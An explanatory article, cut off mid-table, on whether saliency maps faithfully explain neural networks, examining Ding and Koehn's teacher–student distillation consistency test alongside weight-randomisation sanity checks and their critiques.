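# Distilled student models as a test of whether saliency explanations are faithful to a teacher model

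## Saliency maps, faithfulness and distillation

A saliency method scores each part of a model's input, such as a word or a pixel, by its importance to one prediction. The scores for one input make up a saliency map, or attribution. People use these maps to understand why a neural network gave a particular output, for instance which spots on a retinal scan led it to report disease. The true scores are unknown, so nobody can check a map against them directly. In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) proposed an indirect check. They trained a smaller "student" model to imitate the "teacher" model they wanted to explain, ran the same saliency method on both, and measured how well the two sets of scores matched.

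We will use one of their examples throughout. A language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, reads "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" and continues with "are". The verb has to agree with "companies", six words back. "Europe", a singular noun, comes right before the verb, and "U.S." is singular too, so either could have led the model to predict "is". A saliency map for this prediction gives each of the seven words a score, and is meant to show whether "companies" determined the prediction.

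### How saliency methods score an input

Write $S(x)$ for the model's score for the class or word it predicted, and $x_i$ for the $i$-th number in the input. The oldest method here, the vanilla gradient, is the derivative of one with respect to the other:

$$M_i(x) = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated gradient saliency with a linear model, where the weight on each pixel indicates how much that pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the pixels. They used the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, the largest value across the colour channels. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models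 in NLP*, applied the method to text.

The linear approximation holds only near the input, and *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) criticises gradient saliency for treating the score as a linear combination of the inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give a simple example of the problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the vanilla gradient gives $x$ no importance, although $x$ is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

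Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the derivatives along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + u(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,du$$

In the example, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores always add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, a property called completeness. The baseline is usually a black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text. A computer approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

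SmoothGrad deals with a different weakness. Gradient maps of images look speckled, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives jump about over very short distances. They changed an image by an amount no person could see. The network still classified it correctly, but the derivatives at a single pixel changed a good deal. So they averaged the map over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

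$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well for the image network, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference.

Occlusion scores a region of the input by covering it and measuring how much the model's output drops, so it needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" when the square hid the face but left a ball in view. The score of region $i$ is $S(x) - S(x_{\setminus i})$, where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with that region covered. For text,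 one deletes or blanks out a word.

Removing one feature at a time misses cases where two features can stand in for each other. Shapley values, which game theorists devised for sharing out the proceeds of a joint effort, handle this by adding feature $i$ to every possible subset $A$ of the other features and averaging the change in output:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(|F|-|A|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\big]$$

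Here $F$ is the full set of features and $v(A)$ is the model's output when it has only the features in $A$. Most models cannot run with features missing, so Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define $v(A)$ as the model's expected output given the features in $A$, and estimate it by replacing the missing features with values from other data. Their version is called SHAP, and *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) still builds on it. Seven words have 128 subsets, and each extra word doubles that number, so in practice people use only a sample of the subsets.

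Grad-CAM is for convolutional networks, image models that slide small filters over a picture. Each filter $k$ produces a grid $A^k$ of responses showing where its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid in the last convolutional layer by the average derivative of the score with respect to its $Z$ cells, add the weighted grids, and set negative totals to zero:

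$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

The result is coarse, at 14 by 14 cells for the networks the paper mentions, and the method cannot be applied directly to a language model without such grids.

### From embedding dimensions to words

A language model does not take in words as such. It takes in embeddings, one vector of perhaps several hundred numbers per word, and a gradient method scores every number separately. Somebody has to turn those hundreds of scores into one. Ding and Koehn considered two ways of doing it. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the embedding's own value in that dimension and adds up the products. The vector norm is simply the length of the gradient vector. For a word with embedding $e$:

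$$\psi_{\text{GI}} = \sum_d e_d\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_d}, \qquad \psi_{\text{norm}} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial S}{\partial e} \right\rVert$$

Suppose "Europe" had the two-number embedding $(2, -1)$ and the gradient there were $(0.3, 0.8)$. Gradient times input gives $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$, which marks the word as mild evidence against "are". The gradient's norm is about 0.85, which is fairly large but doesn't show whether the word counts for or against "are", because a norm is never negative. That distinction matters in the example sentence, where "U.S." and "Europe" should count against a plural verb if they have any effect. Ding and Koehn therefore used gradient times input for their main results.

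In a linear model, this product is exactly the feature's contribution to the output. But as Smilkov and colleagues note, a pixel with value zero always scores zero, so if zero encodes black, the map can't highlight a black ball on a white background. Integrated Gradients already multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, and with an all-zero baseline one only has to sum over the dimensions. Occlusion and Shapley values can avoid the problem by removing whole words.

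### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating two criteria for judging a saliency map, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with its help, because the sensible-looking maps accompany the correct answers, but none of the maps would reflect how the model decided. In their more worrying case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false explanation.

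Comparing a saliency map with the words people mark as important does not test whether the map is faithful to the model. In the example, anyone who knows English would mark "companies", because that word *should* determine the verb. But the model may have written "are" for a bad reason, such as "are" often following place names in its training text. A faithful map would then highlight "Europe" and disagree with the human labels, while a method that always highlighted the grammatical subject, whatever the model did, would match them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that if people understood the model well enough to supply the right labels, they would not need the explanation.

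Images have the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network may recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, so a map that extends beyond the butterfly may be accurate. Some of the early evidence for saliency methods shows only that the maps are plausible. Smilkov and colleagues looked at whether the highlights fell on the object, and one of Selvaraju and colleagues' tests counted how often the map's peak fell inside the object's annotated area.

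An obvious alternative is to delete the parts of the input with high saliency scores and see whether the prediction changes. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that an image with parts deleted may look unlike anything in the network's training data, and that the prediction score may fall for that reason alone. They could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a bad saliency method from a misbehaving model or an artefact of altering the input.

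Behavioural evidence can still sometimes expose a bad map. Li and colleagues gave a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, the line "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The network correctly classified it as very negative, but the gradient map gave all the weight to the second clause. The network classified that clause alone as positive, so the negative classification must have come from the words to which the map gave no weight. This evidence is persuasive for that sentence because its two clauses express opposite sentiments, but most sentences can't be tested this way.

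### Distillation

The student in Ding and Koehn's check comes from a technique for making models cheaper to run. In distillation, a student learns from the teacher's output probabilities, often together with the true labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its standard form. A classifier ends with a raw score $z_j$, a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. They added a temperature $\tau$:

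$$p_j(z;\tau) = \frac{\exp(z_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\tau)}$$

At $\tau = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature flattens the distribution. For example, if a vocabulary has three words, with logits of 5 for "are", 3 for "have" and 0 for "is", their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 88, 12 and 0.6 per cent. At temperature 4 they are about 53, 32 and 15 per cent, so the student gets a much stronger signal about the answers the teacher did not choose.

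The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, combines the two sources of instruction. In the form that Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, use, with $z^s$ and $z^t$ for the logits of student and teacher, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \sum_j y_j \log p_j(z^s;1)\; -\; (1-\alpha)\,\tau^2 \sum_j p_j(z^t;\tau)\,\log p_j(z^s;\tau)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for missing the true label, where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second term, with weight $1-\alpha$, penalises differences from the teacher's softened probabilities, called soft labels. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the gradients from soft labels shrinking roughly as $1/\tau^2$. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms.

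Soft labels carry more information than the correct answer alone. Hinton and colleagues observe that an image classifier may give a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but one still many times higher than its probability of being a carrot. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) adds that high probabilities for several classes suggest that an image is close to the boundary between them. In the three-word example, a true label would give only "are", whereas the teacher's probabilities also rank "have", which fits a plural subject, above the singular "is".

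Distillation can make a small network much more accurate. On handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues had a big network that made 67 test errors and a smaller one that made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the big one's soft labels, its errors fell to 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected its bias against the unseen digit, the student still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. These figures measure accuracy rather than student fidelity, which is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's. The two differ because two models can each make 70 errors on different images.

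DistilBERT is the historical example of a student that is shallower than its teacher but just as wide. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, halved the number of layers in the text model BERT, which reduced it from 110 million parameters to 66 million, and kept 97 per cent of its performance on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. Besides training the student to match BERT's outputs, they copied every second layer of BERT into it as its starting weights and added a loss term that aligned the direction of its internal vectors with BERT's. Starting from random weights instead lowered the GLUE score by 3.69 points. A student that starts with its teacher's weights may well resemble the teacher internally, but some of that resemblance would come from the copying as well as from training to imitate the teacher.

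### Conflicting maps and no answer key

Ding and Koehn chose the sentence about U.S. companies because the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients score its words differently, for the same model and the same prediction of "are". Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often met conflicting explanations of a single prediction. The data scientists cared about conflicts over which features came top, in what order, and with which sign. In a follow-up study, 24 participants were asked how they resolved such conflicts. In 86 per cent of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

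Part of the disagreement has nothing to do with the obscurity of neural networks. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero for both. Everything about this "model" is in plain view, and the methods still part ways:

| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 |
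| Occlusion (set the feature to 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each row is a correct calculation. A small change in $x_1$ changes the output and a small change in $x_2$ does not, but setting either of them to zero makes the output zero. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring it to Shapley values here is "somewhat subjective". Anyone writing an answer key would first have to decide what "importance" means.

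Even after that decision, there is no answer key for a real network. In 2017 Smilkov and colleagues could not tell whether the speckle in gradient maps showed something true about the network or a defect of the method, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls the matter uncertain. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement between explanation methods as something a developer can reduce while training the model. That may make explanations less confusing for practitioners, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

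## The comparison and the argument behind it

Conflicting maps for one model do not show which saliency method to believe, so Ding and Koehn kept the method fixed and changed the model instead. If a method gives teacher and student very different maps, the blame is meant to fall on the method. They called this the model consistency test, and it has five steps:

1. Distil a smaller student from the teacher.
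2. Give both models the same input and choose one prediction to explain, such as "are" after the seven words about U.S. companies.
3. Apply one saliency method to each model, which produces two lists of seven scores.
4. Compute the correlation between the two lists.
5. Repeat this for every input in a test set and take the average.

The correlation is Pearson's. For teacher scores $a_i$ and student scores $b_i$, with means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, it is

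$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

It equals 1 when the two lists rise and fall exactly in step, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one is the other turned upside down. Here are some invented scores for the example sentence, with two possible students:

| | U.S. | companies | wanting | to | expand | in | Europe | $r$ with teacher |
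|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Student A | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.94 |
| Student B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Student A's map, like the teacher's, puts most of the weight on "companies", while student B's puts most of it on "Europe". Multiplying all of a student's scores by ten would leave $r$ unchanged. This is useful because gradients in two networks can differ in overall size for reasons unrelated to which words matter.

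### The four premises

Getting from "the maps differ" to "the method is unfaithful" takes four premises:

1. The student's outputs match the teacher's.
2. Models with matching outputs reason alike.
3. A faithful method gives similar maps to models that reason alike.
4. Nothing else about the two models or the measurement moves the maps.

If all four premises are true, a faithful method must give the teacher and the student similar maps, so a method that gives them different maps is not faithful. The argument is valid, so it can fail only if a premise is false.

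Ding and Koehn say little about the first two premises. They write that the student learns to mimic the teacher as far as possible, "and thus having similar underlying decision mechanisms". Anyone can measure how well a given student mimics its teacher, but that mimicry leads to similar mechanisms is a much bigger claim about neural networks in general. The third premise is close to a definition of faithfulness, although the word "similar" doesn't specify how similar the maps have to be.

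The fourth is easy to miss because nobody states it. The student has fewer layers than the teacher, and the correlation can depend heavily on a single word. In the table, leaving out the word "companies" would lower student A's correlation from 0.94 to 0.69, with no change in either model.

Other researchers have compared maps across models without relying on imitation. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) measures the distance between explanations of the same example from several models, each trained on a different portion of the data. The rationale is that a good explanation of a decision should hold whether or not the model was trained on that example. The second premise, that imitating a model's outputs is enough to reproduce its reasoning, is specific to the distillation version.

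### The model assumption

That premise comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, who reviewed the literature on evaluating explanations to identify its underlying assumptions. The first they list is the model assumption, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.

The "if and only if" joins two claims of very different strength. If two models process an input in the same way from beginning to end, they will make the same prediction. The model consistency test relies on the converse, that two models making the same prediction must have processed the input in the same way, which is far from obvious. For example, two pupils can both write 56 under $7 \times 8$, one from memory and the other by adding up eights.

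Jacovi and Goldberg's corollary to the assumption is that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. This is nearly the model consistency test. The main difference is that a real student only approximately matches its teacher's decisions, so "the same" has to become "similar" at each step of the argument.

They stated the assumption so that people could argue about it, and left the argument, including any defense, to future work, "by us or others". Ding and Koehn adopted it as a working definition, after noting that "decision mechanism" has no standard meaning and that there is no practical way to compare two decision mechanisms. This was a reasonable way to get a test running, but it means the test's second premise was a convention with no experiment to support it.

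Jacovi and Goldberg also criticize the practice of calling a method unfaithful because it violates an assumption of this kind in one case. They argue that an explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and must be wrong on some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counter-example to any method will therefore find one. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, either for a particular model and task or for a particular region of the input space.

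An average correlation is a matter of degree, so the model consistency test partly provides what they wanted. But a graded score depends on the premises as much as a yes-or-no verdict does. An average of 0.6 could come from a mediocre method, or from an excellent method applied to a student that reasons only partly like its teacher.

### What a disagreement refutes

Write $H$ for the hypothesis that the method is faithful and $P_1$ to $P_4$ for the premises. The argument says that

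$$H \wedge P_1 \wedge P_2 \wedge P_3 \wedge P_4 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the maps agree}$$

so when the maps disagree, what follows is

$$\neg H \vee \neg P_1 \vee \neg P_2 \vee \neg P_3 \vee \neg P_4$$

At least one of the five is false, and the correlation doesn't indicate which.

How much a disagreement should count against the method therefore depends on how much one trusts the four premises. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of each premise, treats them as independent, and expects the maps to differ whenever at least one premise is false. The probability that all four are true is then $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, so even a perfectly faithful method would fail the test about a third of the time. If an unfaithful method fails it 90 per cent of the time, and the two kinds of method seemed equally likely beforehand, a failure raises the probability that the method is unfaithful from 50 to about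 72 per cent. With 70 per cent confidence in each premise, a failure raises it only to 54 per cent.

The case Jacovi and Goldberg use to illustrate their corollary shows how blame can be misplaced. It concerns attention, a component of many language networks that computes a weight for each word and passes a weighted mixture of the words to the next layer. People often read these weights as importance scores. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that they shouldn't, because substituting quite different weights could leave the prediction almost unchanged.

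Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights separately for each input without changing the parameters that compute them, so no actual model produced the substitutes. They trained a second model to match the original model's predictions with different attention weights. The second model succeeded on their binary classification tasks, although its weights differed less from the original's than Jain and Wallace's substitutes had.

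The corollary implies that attention is unfaithful, because the two models make the same decisions but have different attention maps. But attention weights are part of the computation, so even if they are a poor measure of importance, they accurately record one step inside each model. The maps differ because the models weighted the words differently at that step, so the second premise is the one that failed.

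Another experiment by Wiegreffe and Pinter supports this reading. They gave each model's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, the simpler network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights on all words, and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. On one set of medical records, though, the original's and the imitator's weights worked equally well. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, attention provides *an* explanation of a prediction, and the existence of another doesn't rule it out. They did not themselves conclude that attention is unfaithful.

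### A map that ignores the model

A simpler problem is that the maps can agree even when the saliency method ignores both models. A method that scores every word by its number of letters would give the example sentence the scores 2, 9, 7, 2, 6, 2 and 6 for both the teacher and the student. The correlation would be exactly 1 for any student, even an untrained one. The map would also look sensible, because "companies" gets the highest score.

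The equivalent for images is an edge detector, a classical image-processing method that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared its output with maps from several popular saliency methods and found some of them strikingly similar. They warn that a person who sees the outline of a bird, and knows the network classified the image as a bird, will easily mistake the outline for an explanation.

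This also refutes Jacovi and Goldberg's suggestion that a method could in theory be called faithful if it gave the same explanation for every possible model that perfectly mimics the original. An edge detector meets that condition, since it gives the same map for every model. Agreement among models that behave alike is evidence of faithfulness only if the method also gives different maps for models that behave differently.

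Real saliency methods can have a milder form of the same defect. Gradient times input, for example, gives every zero-valued pixel a score of zero, so for a white digit on a black background, most of the map is the same for every model. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers in place of gradients and found that the structure of the image dominated the result. Two models that share only their input can therefore get maps that look related. The problem is less direct for language models, because their word embeddings are learned and may differ between teacher and student.

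### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues supplied a test that would catch the edge detector, because in it the maps ought to change. They took a trained image network and replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input. At each stage they recomputed the saliency map and compared it with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own. A network with random weights has lost what it learned, so a map that stays the same can't depend on what the network learned.

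The vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was randomised. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the maps were compared. The bird in the picture remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation of the signed scores dropped to zero.

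"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also reports a companion test, in which a network was trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about what the images show. If a saliency method produces the same maps for it as for a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't explain the relation between images and labels.

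Weight randomisation and the model consistency test cover for each other rather well. Consider three useless "methods" for the example sentence:

| What the method does | Teacher and student | Trained and randomised model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each word by its length | Same map: passes | Same map: fails |
| Gives each word a fresh random score | Unrelated maps: fails | Unrelated maps: passes |
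| Marks the longest word if the model gives "are" a probability above one half, and the shortest if not | Same map: passes | Different maps: passes |

Word length and random scores each pass one test and fail the other, so running both tests catches them. The third method passes both, because a good student gives "are" nearly the same probability as its teacher, while a randomised model with a vocabulary of thousands of words gives it hardly any. Yet its map carries no information about which words the model used, so passing both tests does not guarantee that a method is informative. The tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* have the same limit on their own. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass both the weight test and the label test and still be uninformative.

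### Revisions of the randomisation test

Later work has strongly criticised weight randomisation, at least as a way to rank saliency methods, and some of that criticism also applies to the model consistency test.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task distorted the results. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains a single digit. A trained network should attend to the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too because the image contains nothing else. The two networks' saliency maps can then be alike even if the saliency method is good.

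They built tasks in which the correct map was known and would differ from a random network's. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop now passed. Its map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its map for a random network highlighted both halves.

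Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but they suspect that this requirement is too weak to distinguish between methods. Their point has the opposite effect on the distillation test, because if the input contains only one thing worth highlighting, a student's map will match its teacher's whether or not the student learned any of the teacher's reasoning.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared two tests of saliency methods. Guided Backprop did badly under weight randomisation, but it clearly beat the gradient methods when they blurred the image regions that each method scored highest and measured how far the network's output fell. They found two causes for this discrepancy.

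The first is noise. The usual image-similarity measure, SSIM, contains the covariance between the two maps, so it is close to zero when the maps are unrelated. Random noise therefore gets a nearly perfect score in a test that rewards low similarity. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, so the vanilla gradient scores well for being erratic. Pearson's correlation also contains a covariance, but in the model consistency test a value near zero counts against a method, so noise lowers its score there.

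The second cause is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. The network is then $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part, still trained, and $g$ is the randomised part above it. If $\phi$ does not respond to some pixel, $g(\phi(x))$ cannot respond to it either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map must give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation, so the two maps should be somewhat similar.

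Strong responses also tend to persist after randomisation. Suppose one group of neurons responds ten times as strongly as another group of equal size, and the next layer has random weights. Binder and colleagues prove that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one only about 3 per cent of the time. Networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, change even less. When Binder's team randomised a single layer of one such network, the output scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have changed little. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass.

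Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One of their versions averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, which removes some of the credit for noise. The gradient methods lost the most by it. The other drops the similarity measure and asks how much more disordered a map becomes when the whole network is random:

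$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the randomised network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the scores, which measures how evenly they spread over their range. Under this version, Guided Backprop ranked above the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 result. Purely random maps did not always come last. The maps from all ten methods changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so every method passed the yes-or-no form of the test, but none did well in absolute terms.

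The yes-or-no form of the test is enough here because the aim is to exclude maps that do not depend on the model. Researchers still use the test in roughly this way. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises every convolutional and linear layer, omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and treats similarity that stays high afterwards as a sign that a method only responds to edges and textures.

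### The same comparison in reverse

Other researchers compare a teacher's saliency maps with a student's to judge the student. They take the saliency method as given and treat similar maps as evidence that distillation has passed on the teacher's way of working.

In *Explainable Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Medical Image Classification*, Mir and Rizvi (2025) used larger teacher models to train a compact student network to classify chest X-rays and tissue samples. They compared heatmaps from teacher and student side by side, using Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients. In the tissue images, both maps highlighted dense cell structures and abnormal tissue. Mir and Rizvi took this as "validating the effectiveness of knowledge distillation" and wrote in their conclusion that the maps support clinical trust.

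Mir and Rizvi compared the heatmaps by eye and did not check Score-CAM itself. In the X-rays, the student's heatmaps covered smaller areas of the lung than the teacher's, and they described the student's attention as more refined. If similar maps show successful transfer and different maps show refinement, it is unclear what result would have counted against the student.

*On Explaining Knowledge Distillation* (2024) is more careful about what it compares. It uses a saliency method called UniCAM to distinguish the teacher's features that a student adopted from those it left behind, and also examines a base model. The adopted features lay mostly on the main object, while those left behind lay in the background or on less relevant parts of the object. The paper concludes that distillation helps a student learn more relevant features. That may be right, but the conclusion depends on UniCAM's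 maps being faithful to the networks involved.

Suppose Score-CAM's heatmaps for a teacher and student have an average correlation of 0.6. This number could measure how faithful Score-CAM is if we assume the student reasons like its teacher, or how closely the student's reasoning matches the teacher's if we assume Score-CAM is faithful. The correlation alone can't establish either assumption. Either interpretation could be reasonable with separate evidence for its assumption, for instance from a task built like the espresso and baboon images, where the correct map is known in advance. Without such evidence, a hospital could approve Score-CAM because the teacher and student get the same heatmaps, then approve the student because Score-CAM gives it the teacher's heatmaps. If the hospital used an edge detector instead of Score-CAM, it would approve both the detector and the student by the same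 reasoning, because the detector would draw the same outline of the lungs for both networks.

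## The 2021 test on language models

Ding and Koehn ran the model consistency test and two other tests on saliency maps from three kinds of language model. They compared the vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad with 30 noisy copies of each input, and Integrated Gradients with 100 steps. Some of the maps that changed when a student replaced its teacher also changed with the same teacher when only the nouns in the sentence were different, so the other two tests matter for interpreting the teacher–student correlations.

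### Teachers and students

The three kinds of model were an LSTM, a QRNN and a Transformer. An LSTM reads a text word by word and updates an internal memory at each step. A QRNN does much of that work for many words in parallel and keeps only a simple word-by-word step, which makes it faster. A Transformer has no running memory, and uses attention to draw directly on any earlier word. Ding and Koehn trained all three on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words, and then distilled a shallower student from each:

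| | Teacher | Student | Parameters removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3 layers, 162 million parameters | 2 layers, 130 million | 19.8% |
| QRNN | 4 layers, 154 million | 3 layers, 135 million | 12.3% |
| Transformer | 16 layers, 247 million | 4 layers, 96 million | 61.1% |

Each student has fewer layers than its teacher but the same width, following the set-up of DistilBERT. The Transformer student is so much shallower than its teacher largely because of memory constraints. The three reductions in depth were not chosen to be comparable, which makes it harder to compare the architectures.

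### Explaining a tag instead of a word

Several parts of the context can affect which word a language model predicts. After "At the polling station people", it may predict "vote" because "people" requires a plural verb and "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing". A faithful saliency map could give both a high score, but a test based only on number agreement would wrongly count the score for "polling station" as an error.

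Ding and Koehn therefore replaced each model's final layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary, with a small new layer called a probe. The probe predicts one of two tags: singular or plural for verbs, masculine or feminine for pronouns. They froze the rest of the model and fitted the probe to correct tags from a smaller Wikipedia collection. Let $h(x)$ be the vector that the frozen part computes for an input, and let $w_{\text{pl}}$ and $w_{\text{sg}}$ be the probe's weights for the two tags. The probability of "plural" then depends only on

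$$(w_{\text{pl}} - w_{\text{sg}})^\top h(x) + b$$

where $b$ is a constant. A word gets a large gradient only if changing it would move $h(x)$ along this one direction. Most of what "polling station" does to favour "vote" over "sing" should therefore drop out. In the sentence about U.S. companies, the prediction to explain becomes "plural" instead of "are".

This makes the maps easier to judge but less directly related to distillation. The students learned to match their teachers' next-word probabilities, whereas the maps explain a tag that was not part of the distillation. A student could closely match its teacher's next-word probabilities and still give some sentences a different tag. Ding and Koehn do not report how often this happened.

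### Four sets of sentences

The researchers built four datasets, two for each kind of agreement. Every example stops just before the verb or pronoun and contains at least one noun that could mislead the model.

PTB comes from the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text with hand-labelled grammar, and includes the sentence about U.S. companies. Ding and Koehn left out easy cases, such as verbs that come straight after their subjects, and kept 1,448 examples from 49,168 sentences. Syneval has 6,280 sentences made from templates, such as "the consultant that loves the parents", where the next verb should be singular even though a plural noun comes right before it.

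For gender, CoNLL has 586 passages from real documents, often several hundred words long. Annotators had marked which mentions refer to the same person, and Ding and Koehn inferred each person's gender from pronouns, titles such as "Mr." and first names. Winobias has 1,000 template sentences such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because". Either "she" or "he" could come next, so there is no correct answer. Ding and Koehn treated the feminine tag as the expected one.

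The teachers predicted the correct tag for 82 to 92 per cent of the PTB examples, but for only 56 to 60 per cent of the Syneval examples, where guessing would get about half right. This low accuracy matters for the model consistency test because a student and its teacher may choose different tags. If both were right 59 per cent of the time on Syneval and their errors were unrelated, they would choose the same tag for only 52 per cent of the sentences. A distilled student's errors are probably related to its teacher's, so the real figure should be higher.

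### Plausibility

For the plausibility test, Ding and Koehn sorted the nouns in each example into two sets. The cue set $C$ contains the nouns with the expected number or gender, and the attractor set $A$ contains those with the opposite one. In the running example, $C$ contains "companies", and $A$ contains "U.S." and "Europe". If the model predicts the expected tag, a map with word scores $\psi(w)$ passes when

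$$\max_{w \in C} \psi(w) > \max_{w \in A} \psi(w)$$

If the model predicts the other tag, the map passes when the inequality is reversed. So if the model wrongly predicts "singular", the map should give its highest score to "U.S." or "Europe".

The reversal makes this test better than a plain comparison with human labels, because a method that always highlighted the grammatical subject would fail whenever the model was wrong. With the Transformer on Syneval, such a method would pass about 59 per cent of the time, while SmoothGrad passed 90 per cent. But on PTB the Transformer is right so often that always highlighting the subject would pass about 92 per cent of the time and beat all three real methods.

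These are the fractions of maps that passed:

| | PTB | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
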